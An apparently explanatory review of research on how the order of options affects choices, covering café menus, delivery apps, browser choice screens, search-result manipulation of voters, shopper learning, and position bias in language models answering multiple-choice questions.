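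The average gain is also uncertain. Its 95% range would be about 5% to 42% if every order were an independent decision, but it is probably wider because some customers ordered several things or came back on other days, and nobody recorded how many. The waiters knew that the menu had changed, though not what Dayan and Bar-Hillel were testing. The study excluded orders from people who had not looked at the menu, such as regulars, so the effect on the café's total sales would have been smaller.

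The lists had four to ten items, and their length varied with the type of food. Dayan and Bar-Hillel found no sign that length mattered, but they did not test menus as long as 40 dishes in a column. Both experiments took place in Israel, mostly with students and young professionals.

### Later menus, mostly on screens

Field tests elsewhere have not clearly confirmed the result. Pinger and colleagues (2016) found the opposite in a restaurant experiment, where customers chose dishes in the middle of the menu 5% more often than those at the edges.

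Wyse, Gabrielyan and colleagues ran a larger trial in six Australian primary schools (*Can changing the position of online menu items increase selection of fruit and vegetable snacks?*). Some schools moved fruit and vegetable snacks to the first and last places on the online canteen menu. Over eight weeks, 1,938 students placed 16,109 orders. The odds that an order included one of these snacks rose by a factor of 1.14 relative to the other schools, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.63.

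Wyse and colleagues concluded that the new positions did not increase how often these snacks were chosen. However, the range of effects consistent with the data is wide because the trial assigned whole schools rather than individual students. The range excludes a doubling but includes both no effect and an increase of a fifth, like the one in the Tel Aviv café.

Tests on simulated menus have found larger effects from placing items at the top. Medical Xpress' *Online menus should put healthy food first* (2021) describes a Flinders University study in which women were 30 to 40% more likely to order healthy food when it was at the top of an online menu. According to Today's Dietitian, 182 women used this menu, a single column with four healthy items and eight unhealthy ones. *Position Matters?*, a University of British Columbia student project by Hong, Szeto and colleagues with 374 participants,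 tested a vegan pizza at the top, middle and bottom of a menu and found no statistically significant differences.

In *The impact of altering restaurant and menu option position on food selected* (Bianchi, Luick and colleagues, 2023), 9,003 British users of food-delivery apps chose a meal on a simulated app with a list of restaurants and a list of each restaurant's dishes. The control group saw both lists in random order, and other groups saw one or both with the lowest-calorie options first.

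| What the app sorted by calories | Change in the basket, compared with random order |
|---|---|
| Dishes only | −88 kcal |
| Restaurants only | −161 kcal |
| Restaurants and dishes | −209 kcal |

Sorting the restaurants made more difference than sorting the dishes. One likely reason is that people see only the dishes from the restaurant they choose, so the order of the restaurants also affects which dishes they see. The order also affected spending. In the three groups shown, baskets were cheaper than under random order. When Bianchi and colleagues sorted by an index of calories and price instead, baskets contained 117 fewer kcal but cost more.

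*Choice architecture promotes sustainable choices in online food-delivery apps* compared the effect of order with the effects of carbon labels and a tax on meat. Listing the restaurants and dishes with the smallest carbon footprint first changed the average person's choice more than labels or the tax did. Labels and the tax worked only for people who already knew more about food and the climate. The article notes that some field experiments have found labels and taxes to be more effective than they were in this study.

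*Leveraging choice architecture to promote healthier online food choices*, by Valencia-Torres, Panayotidis and colleagues, reports a trial on a live app, run with Deliveroo and the restaurant chain Maki & Ramen between June and December 2025. The trial changed the order of menu items, made a lower-calorie noodle the default and prompted customers to switch to a lighter broth. Calories per ramen dish fell by an average of 47 kcal, or 5%, with no significant change in revenue. According to the University of Cambridge's *Healthy choices in online delivery apps*, the restaurants applied all three changes together, so the trial cannot show how much of the reduction came from order. The noodle default alone would cut calories even if everyone ordered the same dish as before.

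The delivery-app trials give good evidence that being at the top of a scrolling list helps an item, at least in simulations, but they do not separately measure an advantage for the last place. The student project tested the bottom of the menu and found no significant difference. Evidence for a last-place advantage still comes mainly from Dayan and Bar-Hillel.

### Where the middle wins

When the goods are identical, the middle can have a much larger advantage than the ends of a menu do. Christenfeld (1995), in *Choices from Identical Options*, recorded which row people took from when a supermarket stocked the same product in four rows. The two middle rows supplied 71% of purchases, about two and a half times as much as the two outer rows. People also avoided the ends when choosing a toilet cubicle or marking a box on a questionnaire.

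Attali and Bar-Hillel (2003), in *Guess Where*, studied single multiple-choice questions and found that both the people who write them and the people who guess the answers also prefer middle positions to extreme ones, by up to 3 or 4 to 1. Suppose a test has four answers per question, and its writers put the right one in each middle position 37.5% of the time and in each end position 12.5% of the time. A student who knows nothing and always marks the second answer will score 37.5% instead of 25%. Professional test makers remove nearly all of this bias by balancing the answer key.

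A display with four options makes these tasks easy to compare, because the two middle options together should get 50% of the choices if position has no effect.

| Task | Share choosing one of the two middle options |
|---|---|
| Guessing the answer to a single question | up to 75–80% |
| Taking one of four identical rows of goods from a shelf | 71% |
| Choosing a wine from a horizontal row | 68% |
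| Choosing a taco from a horizontal row | 60% |
| Choosing a taco from a vertical list | 46% |
| Choosing a wine from a vertical list | 44% |
| Choosing an appetizer from the pizzeria menu | 43% |

The figures for tacos and wines come from *Position Effects of Menu Item Displays in Consumer Choices* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2018), in which 202 Americans were asked to imagine choosing one of each. The options and their descriptions were the same in both layouts. A second experiment, in which 155 people chose among five cocktails, gave a similar result. The middle three got 71% of choices in a row and 55% in a column, compared with the 60% expected by chance. These experiments are good evidence that layout matters, but weaker evidence that items at the ends of a column have an advantage, because in each column the ends beat chance only slightly, by an amount that could easily be luck.

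Kim and colleagues suggest that people take in a row more easily than a column and so pay less attention to the middle of a column. The rows of tacos are a problem for Bar-Hillel's view that people favour the ends when they have to read the options, because people had to read the taco descriptions in rows too and still favoured the middle.

People sometimes favour the middle option in a column too, which is a problem for the layout account. The Psychologist describes an experiment with five identical pairs of white socks pinned one above another, in which people favoured the middle pair and avoided the bottom two. People don't have to read socks, so perhaps options at the ends have an advantage only when the options are in a column and have to be read. That would fit both sets of results but not explain why Pinger's restaurant customers favoured the middle.

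People do not always reach for the middle either. Paul Rozin and colleagues found that people at a salad bar with three rows of food under a plastic guard took more from the outer rows than from the middle row, which was the furthest to reach. Christenfeld found a similar exception when people chose between routes of equal length with the same number of turns. They tended to take the first or last available route, most often the last. He considered whether all these habits save mental effort.

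Some advantages of the middle position seem unrelated to reaching or reading. The marketing researchers Ana Valenzuela and Priya Raghubir showed people a photograph of job candidates and found a preference for the person in the middle, which they attribute to the center-stage heuristic. Rodway and colleagues report that Bar-Hillel would expect people to favor the ends if they named their choice aloud instead of making it by hand. As of 2016, nobody had run that experiment, which would help decide between the two explanations.

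Position effects can depend on the question asked as well as the display. Rodway and colleagues showed people five pictures and found that the middle one had an advantage when people chose the picture they preferred, but not when they chose the one they liked least.

### Choosing a browser

Since March 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest technology platforms, has required iPhones and Android phones to show users a choice screen, a list from which they pick their default browser. CERRE (2023), a think tank on regulation in Europe, had warned that the number and order of the options could steer users without their noticing. The European consumer organisation BEUC also wanted regulators to consider both carefully (*An effective choice screen under the DMA*, 2023).

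The best evidence on position comes from Akesson, Luca and colleagues (2023) in *Can browser choice screens be effective?* They asked 12,000 people in Germany, Spain and Poland to set up a simulated Samsung phone or Windows computer. About 9,500 of them saw a choice screen with the four leading browsers in random order.

| Browser | Share when listed first | Share when listed fourth | Relative fall |
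|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 63% | 56% | 11% |
| Firefox | 23% | 19% | 16% |
| Samsung Internet or Edge | 17% | 11% | 38% |
| Opera | 5.2% | 3.9% | 26% |

Chrome lost the most percentage points but the smallest proportion of its share, probably because many people were looking for it. Samsung Internet and Edge, the browsers that came with the simulated devices, depended most on position. The fourth place was never the last, so these figures cannot show whether being last helps, as it did on the café menu.

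Order had a stronger effect on the phone, which listed browsers in a column, than on the computer, which showed them in rows. Moving from first to fourth place cut Samsung Internet's share on the phone from 15% to 7.5% and Edge's share on the computer from 19% to 14%. Order did not significantly affect Firefox's or Opera's share on the computer. Layout may explain the difference between devices, but each layout appeared on only one kind of device.

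Averaged over the four places, Samsung Internet and Edge got about 13% of choices, so always being listed first would add about four percentage points, an increase of about 30%. Random order prevents any company from securing this advantage, although individual users may still favour whichever browser is at the top.

According to 9to5Mac, Apple must list browsers in random order so that Safari does not stand out. Android has a similar screen for search engines, and Google once auctioned places on it. Digital Thrive, a company blog, says that Google stopped charging for places in September 2021. The screen now shows up to 12 search engines, the five most used and seven drawn from the rest, in an order that changes each time the screen appears.

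Other features of a choice screen can matter as much as order. In the experiment, the share choosing the device's own browser rose from 11% to 19% when the screen appeared only after people clicked that browser's icon. List length affected small browsers most. Eight less popular ones together got 5.5% of choices when the screen showed all of them, and 1.7% when it showed only one, picked at random.

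Mozilla, which makes Firefox, commissioned the experiment and employed two of its four authors, though it did not make publication depend on the results. Mozilla wants to go further than random order and bar operating system makers from putting their own browsers in the most prominent place, a rule that would benefit Firefox.

Usage data show that choice screens affect browser use outside simulations. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared Firefox's daily users in the 27 EU countries with those in 43 other countries. From 15 months after the EU's choice-screen rule took effect, Firefox had 113% more users on iPhones and 12% more on Android than it would have had without the rule. Apple showed the screen to existing users, while Google showed it mainly on new devices. Mozilla's data do not record where Firefox appeared on each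 user's list, so they cannot show how much position contributed.

Browser choice screens randomize only the order of the list, not the placement of icons on the home screen. On most Android phones, Chrome stays in the bottom row of the home screen even after the user picks another browser. On iPhones with recent software, a browser newly downloaded from the choice screen replaces Safari in that row.

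Kandula, Cohney and Mayer (2026) are directly testing position effects in search engine choice on real phones. *Competition by Design* describes their experiment, in which some iPhone users choose from a list that begins with Google, others from a list that ends with it, and a third group from a list that leaves it out. The researchers will then track which search engines people use, which should show whether any position effect lasts once people have used the one they picked.

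### From lunch to larger decisions

Suppose a hospital board is choosing one of ten proposals from a printed list. If the café's average effect applied, a proposal at an end of the list would be chosen over an equally good one in the middle by about 55 to 45. If nine members in ten preferred the middle proposal on its merits, the end proposal's share of the vote would rise only from 10% to about 12%. As in elections, order is most likely to decide the outcome when the options are close.

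None of these experiments deliberately varied the stakes. The students had a one in 240 chance of eating what they picked, while the café's customers paid for what they ordered, but items at the ends of the menu's lists got almost the same share of choices in both groups. In the browser experiment, order affected which browser people expected to use six months later about as much as it affected their first pick. But a poor dessert or browser does little harm, so neither result shows what people do when they would bear the consequences of a serious mistake.

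Higher stakes could weaken or strengthen a position effect. A board member has more reason than a diner to read the whole list, which should weaken it. But a proposal takes much longer to read than the words "carrot cake", and the cognitive-cost model predicts larger effects when each option takes more effort to consider. The board may also have to approve or reject all ten proposals instead of choosing one. In that case, members could consider proposals low on the list less carefully, an effect that counts of food orders cannot measure.

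Dayan and Bar-Hillel recommend putting sugary drinks in the middle of the list so that fewer people order them. Someone preparing the board's papers could do the same with an unwelcome proposal, without omitting or misrepresenting it. At the café's average rate, the proposal would lose about a fifth of its support, which could change the result of a close vote.

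## Laboratory experiments with ranked information

A ranked list can also influence a choice between options that are not on the list. A voter might search for two candidates, read a few of the results and then decide how to vote. The order of the results can affect which pages she opens and how much she trusts them. Researchers test this by building a mock search engine, showing different people the same pages in different orders and comparing their opinions afterwards.

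### The same pages in opposite orders

In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published the best-known experiments of this kind, which involved 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. They call the shift in voters' opinions the search engine manipulation effect (SEME). Epstein (2023) attached the paper to his testimony to the US Senate.

The first three experiments took place in San Diego, with 102 people in each. The subject was Australia's 2010 election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, chosen because Americans were unlikely to have a view on it. People read short biographies of the two candidates and said how they would vote. They then spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine with 30 real search results, six to a page, and said again how they would vote.

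Everyone had the same 30 results. One group saw the results most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last. Another group saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. In the second and third experiments, Epstein and Robertson disguised the bias by swapping one result near the top with one near the bottom, so the first page included one result for the other side. A fourth experiment repeated the third online with 2,100 Americans.

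| Experiment | People who saw a biased order | Favoured candidate's votes before | Votes after | Relative rise | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22 |
| San Diego, rival's result in fourth place | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 28 |
| San Diego, rival's result in third place | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16 |
| Online, rival's result in third place | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 19 |

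The relative rise is the figure that Epstein and Robertson report. They call it "vote manipulation power" and define it as

(x′ − x) / x

where x is the number of people who chose the favoured candidate before searching and x′ the number who did so afterwards. If 50 people in 100 start as supporters, a rise of 37% brings the total to 68 or 69, a gain of 18 or 19 points. It does not mean that 37% of voters changed their minds. Like any relative measure, vote manipulation power also depends on the starting point.

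Later accounts have blurred this difference. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, from the same series of studies, describes the 2015 experiments as shifting the preferences of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters". The 80% is the relative rise among moderate Republicans in the online experiment. If half of them supported the favoured candidate at the start, an 80% rise would mean a net change of 40 people in 100. Moderate Republicans were also the most susceptible of the many groups Epstein and Robertson examined, and the highest of many estimates is usually an overestimate.

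Comparing the groups after the search avoids the problem of the starting point. In the online experiment, 70% of those who saw the pro-Gillard order chose her, compared with 54% of the control group and 33% of those who saw the pro-Abbott order. Because people were randomly assigned to the groups, this is strong evidence that the order changed what they said. The 37-point difference between the two biased orders is far larger than any average effect of ballot order. But reordering 30 search results can change nearly everything a person reads, while moving a name on a ballot doesn't change the information voters have about the candidate.

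The small San Diego experiments are less reliable. In the one without a disguise, almost all of the gain came from the pro-Gillard group, where her votes rose from 8 to 22 out of 34. Abbott's votes in the pro-Abbott group rose only from 23 to 24. Gillard started with 17 votes in the control group, so part of her rise in the pro-Gillard group may be a recovery from an unusually low start there.

### Candidates people already know

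The fifth experiment tested 2,150 undecided voters who had not yet voted in India's 2014 general election. The search results favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. The voters rated their familiarity with each candidate at about 8 out of 10. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 10.6% in relative terms, less than a third of the figure for the online experiment with Americans. With three candidates, a favoured one would start with about a third of the votes, so the gain was probably three or four percentage points.

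Epstein and Robertson also report a figure of 19.8% for India, calculated after leaving out 56 people who reacted against the bias. They argue that a search engine could avoid sending biased rankings to such people. But a company would have to identify them in advance, and removing them after seeing their answers is certain to make the effect look larger. The 10.6% figure is the better estimate of the rankings' effect.

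Familiarity probably explains part of the difference between the countries. In the American online experiment, the relative rise was 38.7% among people who knew little about the Australian candidates and 19.3% among those who said they knew them well. In India the figures were 13.7% and 10.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

All five experiments measured what people said they would do immediately after one search. But Epstein (2016), in *The power of Big Data to control the outcome of elections*, claimed that Google had been deciding more than a quarter of the world's national elections for several years. The experiments cannot support this claim, because they show the effect of a deliberately one-sided ranking but provide no evidence that Google's rankings are one-sided.

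A rough calculation shows how much the other assumptions matter. Suppose 10% of voters are undecided, 60% of those search for the candidates, and all who search see results biased toward the same candidate. A gain of 18.6 points, as in the American online experiment, would move 1.1% of all votes and change the margin between two candidates by 2.2 points. A gain of 3.5 points, roughly the Indian result, would move only 0.2% of all votes. Either shift could decide a very close election, but the calculation leaves out what voters hear from campaigns, newspapers and friends after they search.

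Epstein and Robertson reply that a candidate can answer a rival's advertisement but not a search engine's ranking, and that a dominant search engine could show biased results for months. Epstein, Newland and Tang tested repetition in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (2025), with 1,488 undecided American voters on simulations of Google, X and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. They report that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce increasingly large shifts. But a spoken answer from Alexa is not a ranked list, so that part of the work concerns biased content more than order.

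### What warnings change

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the online experiment with the British election of 2015, in which David Cameron faced Ed Miliband. They recruited 3,600 people from 39 countries, though 86% were American and 11% Indian. A third saw no warning. Another third saw a warning banner above the results, showing which candidate the ranking favoured. The rest saw the banner and a label on each result showing which candidate that result favoured.

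| What people saw | Relative rise for the favoured candidate | People who complained of bias |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 39.0% | 8.1% |
| Banner | 22.1% | 21.5% |
| Banner and labels | 13.8% | 23.4% |

The 39.0% figure is close to the earlier 37.1%, so the effect does not depend on one obscure Australian election. The 39.0% covers only people who saw a biased ranking, who were two thirds of the 1,200 people shown no warning. The warnings clearly reduced the effect but did not remove it.

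The last column is an unreliable measure of how many people noticed the bias. To avoid suggesting that the results were biased, Epstein and colleagues asked people only whether anything about the results had bothered them, then searched their comments for words such as "slanted". Even among those who saw a banner announcing the bias, fewer than a quarter wrote such a comment. The 2015 paper used the same kind of question, so its claim that a disguised ranking can leave everyone unaware of the bias is weaker than it sounds.

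In both studies, among people who saw no warning, those who complained of bias shifted further towards the favoured candidate than those who did not. In the 2017 study, the relative rises were 67.9% and 36.8%. One suggested explanation is that people trust search engines so much that they take the bias as a sign of the better candidate. But people chose whether to complain, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how long they read. The warnings were randomly assigned, so they are better evidence about awareness, and they weakened the effect.

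A control group saw results that alternated between the two candidates, and Epstein and colleagues say that only this order prevented the effect completely. Alternating the results leaves no favoured candidate for people to shift towards. It also puts three results for each side on the first page, which changes what people read as well as the order they read it in.

### Fracking, AI and sexual orientation

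Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, applied the method to three questions that do not involve candidates: whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. The 1,137 participants all lived in the United States and had said they held no strong beliefs on the topic. The data date from March 2016.

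| Topic | People who saw a biased order | Chose the favoured view before | Chose it after | Relative rise | Gain in points | Noticed the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 246 | 124 | 155 | 25.0% | 13 | 38% |
| Fracking | 286 | 136 | 178 | 30.9% | 15 | 50% |
| Sexual orientation | 252 | 135 | 159 | 17.8% | 10 | 29% |

The effect was smaller than in the elections with unfamiliar candidates but larger than in India. It appeared even though many people noticed the bias, which the researchers had not disguised this time. The fracking experiment also shows why a control group is necessary. On a scale from −5 to +5, the control group, who saw alternating results, moved 0.73 points against fracking, so the anti-fracking pages were more persuasive. Those who saw the pro-fracking pages first moved 0.70 points in favour, a difference of about 1.4 points from the control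 group.

Epstein and Li acknowledge that they did not measure how long the shifts lasted. They explain SEME as a habit learned from using search engines. By their account, about 86% of searches are for simple facts, and the right answer is almost always at the top. People come to trust high-ranked results and carry that trust over to questions with no single right answer, such as whether fracking is safe. This is a theory of position-specific beliefs, but none of these experiments tests it against the simpler possibility that people read only the first few pages they come to.

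### Which pages people open

In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) included a standard search engine manipulation effect (SEME) condition with 208 people, who opened 4.25 results on average. The usual mock search engine shows six results on its first page, and in the undisguised ranking all six favour the same candidate. Someone who opens four of them therefore reads nothing favouring the other candidate, and might have formed the same opinion if the search engine had left out that candidate's pages.

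The ratings in that experiment suggest that such one-sided reading moved votes by making people think less of the candidate whose supporters' pages were further down in the search results. Their impression of that candidate fell from 7.07 to 4.42 out of 10, while their impression of the favoured candidate hardly changed, going from 7.10 to 6.90.

Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, distinguish two ways a biased ranking could persuade people. In an exposure effect, people adopt the majority view among the pages they read. In what they call an order effect, people give more weight to a page because it ranked higher. Both are position effects in the broad sense, because moving the pages changes opinions, but only an order effect could influence someone who reads every page.

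To reduce exposure effects, the researchers put all ten search results on one page, five on each side of a question. The questions included whether zoos should exist and whether obesity is a disease. The 364 participants had mild opinions or none, and they had to spend at least two minutes on the page. Some saw the two sides mixed together, some saw a moderately biased order, and some saw all five results for one side above all five for the other.

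People's opinions moved by an average of about one point on a seven-point scale after reading. The size of the change did not differ significantly between the three orders (p = 0.19). In a Bayesian analysis, which can measure support for the absence of an effect, the data were 8.6 times more likely if the degree of bias made no difference than if it did. Draws and colleagues concluded that order effects may not drive SEME.

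Their main test had a serious weakness because it measured how far opinions moved but ignored the direction. Suppose that with a mixed order, half of the readers move one point in favour of zoos and half move one point against. With the pro-zoo results first, three quarters move one point in favour and one quarter move one point against. The average movement is one point in both cases, so the test would find no difference, even though the second order shifted opinion by half a point in favour of zoos. The preregistered plan, which they published before collecting data, took direction into account. They dropped direction because half of the biased rankings favoured each side, so the shifts would have cancelled out. Counting movement towards the favoured side as positive would have solved that problem.

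They do report the directions separately, in an analysis they had not planned.

| Order | Average change, supporting results first | Average change, opposing results first | Supporting share of opened results, supporting first | Supporting share of opened results, opposing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little bias | +0.13 | +0.11 | 53% | 49% |
| Moderate bias | +0.21 | +0.04 | 66% | 44% |
| Extreme bias | +0.50 | −0.17 | 74% | 32% |

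With the most biased order, opinions differed by 0.67 points depending on which side came first (p = 0.01). Because the order was random, this is some evidence that it changed opinions, though an unplanned test with this p-value could be a false positive. Epstein and Li list the study among the partial or full replications of SEME. That description fits this table better than it fits the study's own conclusion.

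The last two columns suggest that order may have influenced opinions by changing which pages people opened. People opened more of the pages near the top, and those who opened a larger share of supporting pages became more supportive (a correlation of 0.34). Among the 77 people who opened equal numbers from each side, which side came first made no significant difference (p = 0.85). But people chose what to open, so the correlation may partly reflect opinions that were already forming, and a comparison of 77 people could easily miss a modest effect.

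Eye-tracking shows what people looked at as well as what they clicked. Bing Pan, Joachims and colleagues used it in the experiment with reversed Google results. Students looked at more results than usual but only partly made up for the bad order, so they could still end up with a different set of pages. Draws and colleagues' participants read quite far down compared with those in earlier research. The share who opened a result fell from about 55% at the top to 15% at the sixth place and below. In earlier studies, including Pan and colleagues' *In Google We Trust* (2007), it fell to about 3% at the tenth.

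The 2017 warnings suggest that exposure may not fully explain the effect. The banner on its own cut the relative rise from 39% to 22%, but it did not clearly change which results people clicked on (p = 0.07) or how long they spent on each (p = 0.30). If people read much the same pages but were persuaded less, they must have discounted what they read. However, these tests could have missed some change in reading.

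In the search engine manipulation effect (SEME) experiments, people chose what to read, so order and exposure changed together, and the results can't show whether order alone persuades. If the effect comes mostly from exposure, it shows that people form opinions from incomplete reading, and anyone who reads all the pages should be largely safe from it. If people also give a page more weight because of its rank, a committee that reads every document would still be open to influence. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having everyone read the same pages in full, in different orders and with the ranks visible.

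### Separating effort from expectation

Fong and colleagues had more control over what people could learn. In Weitzman's search model, shoppers may neglect products low on a list because reaching them takes effort or because they expect those products to be worse. To separate these two causes, the researchers asked 961 people to shop from lists of ten imaginary products. Each product had a visible bonus averaging 20 points and another averaging 40 that appeared only when the shopper clicked. Each click cost one point. Shoppers kept both bonuses of the one product they chose, and 400 points were worth a dollar.

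Every shopper completed ten rounds, with new products each time. Chance assigned them to one of three conditions.

| Order of the list | What shoppers knew about it | Possible causes of a position effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random, disclosed | That it was random | Effort |
| Random, undisclosed | Nothing | Effort, and expectations from other websites |
| Mostly by hidden bonus, best first | Nothing | Effort, expectations from other websites, and lessons learned during the experiment |

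Effort here includes attention and the habit of reading downwards. To estimate the part of the position effect due to belief, researchers take the effect in the sorted list and subtract the effect in the list that people were told was in random order. This assumes that people understood and believed what they were told.

Shoppers favoured high places in all three conditions. In the random lists, moving a product down one place reduced its chance of a click by as much as taking 0.3 points off its visible bonus. In the sorted list, the figure was 0.55 points. By this simple comparison, effort accounts for a little over half of the position effect in the sorted list. In Fong and colleagues' full search model, effort accounts for 35% of the gap between first and tenth place, and beliefs account for 65%. These shares apply to the sorted list, which put the better products first; if shoppers knew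 the order was random, beliefs would account for none of the gap.

The position effect was about the same whether or not shoppers were told that the order was random. This was true even in the first round, so shoppers showed no sign of bringing expectations from other websites. Frequent online shoppers behaved like everyone else. These results count somewhat against Epstein and Li's theory that daily searching trains people to trust the top of any list, although a list of point values may not remind people of Google.

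People in the sorted condition formed their beliefs slowly, from experience during the experiment. The hidden bonus of the first product they clicked on rose by about 0.3 points each round, which is less than three points over ten rounds, on an average of 40. No such trend appeared in the random lists, where there was nothing to learn.

Shoppers also moved around the list more than most click models allow. They usually clicked on only one product, but when they clicked on several, they went back up to a higher one 62% of the time. By contrast, Chapelle and Zhang discarded only about 3% of web searches for out-of-order clicks.

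### When the order turns against the shopper

The second study, with 3,533 people, tested what happens when a ranking that people have learned to trust becomes unreliable. Participants shopped from lists of 20 products over 15 rounds. Some had a sorted list throughout. For others, the order changed without notice after five or ten rounds. In one version it became random. In another, the two products with the lowest hidden bonuses moved into the top two places, to imitate self-preferencing by a platform that gains from selling worse products.

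After the change, shoppers clicked on more products per round because the ones at the top now disappointed them. But they took several rounds to adjust, and the preference for high positions they had learned from the earlier order persisted. When the list became random, they still favoured the top more than people who knew from the start that it was random.

The average earnings give a rough idea of what this delay cost.

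| Rounds with the two worst products on top | Average points per round, over all 15 rounds | Implied loss in each of those rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.97 | – |
| Last 5 | 68.95 | 3.1 |
| Last 10 | 68.98 | 1.5 |

The loss in the last column is the difference between each group's total and that of the shoppers whose list stayed sorted. People who faced the bad order for ten rounds lost about as much in total as people who faced it for five, or about half as much per round. Learning would produce this pattern, but the people with only five bad rounds had also spent longer learning to trust the top of the list.

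The delay matters for experiments that briefly shuffle a website's list to measure how much effort it takes to reach low-ranked items, because researchers may mistake the expectations visitors formed before the shuffle for effort. A model built on their estimate treats the preference for high places as fixed, so it predicts that shoppers will keep clicking on the two bad products indefinitely. Fong and colleagues calculated that self-preferencing would reduce consumer surplus, the value shoppers get from their purchases after costs, by 3.3% under such a model and by 0.84% under one in which shoppers learn.

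Self-preferencing can still do harm despite the lower figure, which leaves out sellers who lose business when the platform moves their products down. The imitation was also mild, since everything from third place on was still in a helpful order, and the figure depends on how quickly people learn. Fong and colleagues suggest running ranking experiments until shoppers have adjusted, or asking shoppers directly what they expect at each place. When shoppers learn slowly, assuming that their beliefs are already correct is a poor substitute, because it can even give the wrong sign for the estimated effort of reaching low places.

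These shoppers saw the hidden bonus immediately after every click and played 15 rounds in a row, so they had nearly ideal conditions for noticing a bad ranking. A traveller who books one hotel a year gets far less feedback. Someone who reads six slanted pages about a candidate may get none, so she has little chance of learning that the top results misled her and that lower ones would have served her better.

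## How language models choose from ordered lists

People favour the top of a list partly because reaching lower items takes effort. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, receives the whole list at once in its prompt, but its choice can still depend on the order of the items. This is called position bias. It affects travellers who ask a chatbot which hotel to book, and companies that use models to look up customers' records or grade other models' answers.

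### How to test for position bias

Researchers test language models as they test people, by changing only the order of the options and counting how often the answer changes. Suppose a researcher shows a model 100 pairs of answers, each pair in both orders. For 80 pairs, the model picks the same answer both times. For 15 it picks whichever comes first, and for 5 whichever comes second. Its choice changes with the order in 20% of the pairs, but that figure doesn't show which position it favors. Across all 200 comparisons, it picks the answer shown first 110 times and the one shown second 90 times, a net preference for first place of only 10 percentage points.

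Some answers change even when the order of the list stays the same, because models usually generate text with some randomness. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) ran identical prompts twice in a simulation of retail customer service. One OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, behaved differently the second time in about 5% of cases, and another, gpt-5.4-mini, in about 13%. Reordering a list therefore shows position bias only if it changes answers more often than repeating the same prompt does.

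### The right answer in each slot

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, used a standard test for language models, with about 14,000 four-option questions on 57 subjects. They gave each model the whole test four times, with the right answer always at A, then always at B, C and D. Their measure of bias is

gap = accuracy in the best slot − accuracy in the worst slot

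The accuracy gap is near zero for a model that ignores position and 100 points for a model that always answers A, because that model scores 100% when the right answer is at A and 0% otherwise.

The table gives the gaps, in percentage points, for seven of the eight models. The numbers in the Qwen names show how many billions of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) each one has. DeepSeek-V4 has 1,600 billion parameters.

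| Model | Answering directly | Answering directly after five examples | Told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias and that step-by-step reasoning reduces it. The evidence for reasoning is stronger, since adding "Let's think step by step" narrowed the gap in six of the eight models. The smallest model is clearly the worst, but the others do not improve steadily with size. Averaged over all the ways of asking, the gap was 3.8 points for Qwen3-32B, 4.6 for DeepSeek-V4 and 4.4 for GPT-5.2.

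The prompt can add to the bias. DeepSeek-V3.2's gap rose from 1.6 to 10.1 points when the prompt included five sample questions with answers, perhaps because the correct answers in the samples were not spread evenly over the four letters. The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so the test can't distinguish a preference for first place from a preference for the letter A.

The gap was often larger in languages other than English, even with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.2's gap rose from 3.6 points in English to 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 2.9 to 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's stayed below 3.5 points in all five languages. The tests in other languages used only 1,425 questions each, and a gap cannot be negative, so chance alone could produce a gap of about two points, but not one of 20.

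"Thinking" models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Li and colleagues call them nearly immune to position bias, but on the multiple-choice test they tried thinking mode only on the two DeepSeek models. It narrowed DeepSeek-V3.2's gap, while DeepSeek-V4 had little bias even without it. The team tested GPT-5.2 without thinking mode, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

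Earlier research found that models often miss information in the middle of a long prompt, an effect known as "lost in the middle". To see whether this still happens, Li and colleagues gave each model 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document from the start of the prompt to the end in five steps. In English, accuracy varied by 6.8 points for the smallest model and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions per language, a difference of two or three points could be due to chance, so larger models show little sign of the effect on prompts of this length.

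### Lists of up to 160 options

In practice, models face lists much longer than four options. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models between 5 and 160 options, exactly one of which was correct. Most of the models were small and freely downloadable, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini. The tasks included finding the document relevant to a question and picking a patient's diagnosis.

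Accuracy fell as the lists grew, which could happen without any position bias because a longer list contains more wrong answers. But the models' choices also shifted towards the front, more strongly when there were more options. This shift persisted when Lin and colleagues reversed the numbers on the options, so a bias towards low numbers could not alone explain it.

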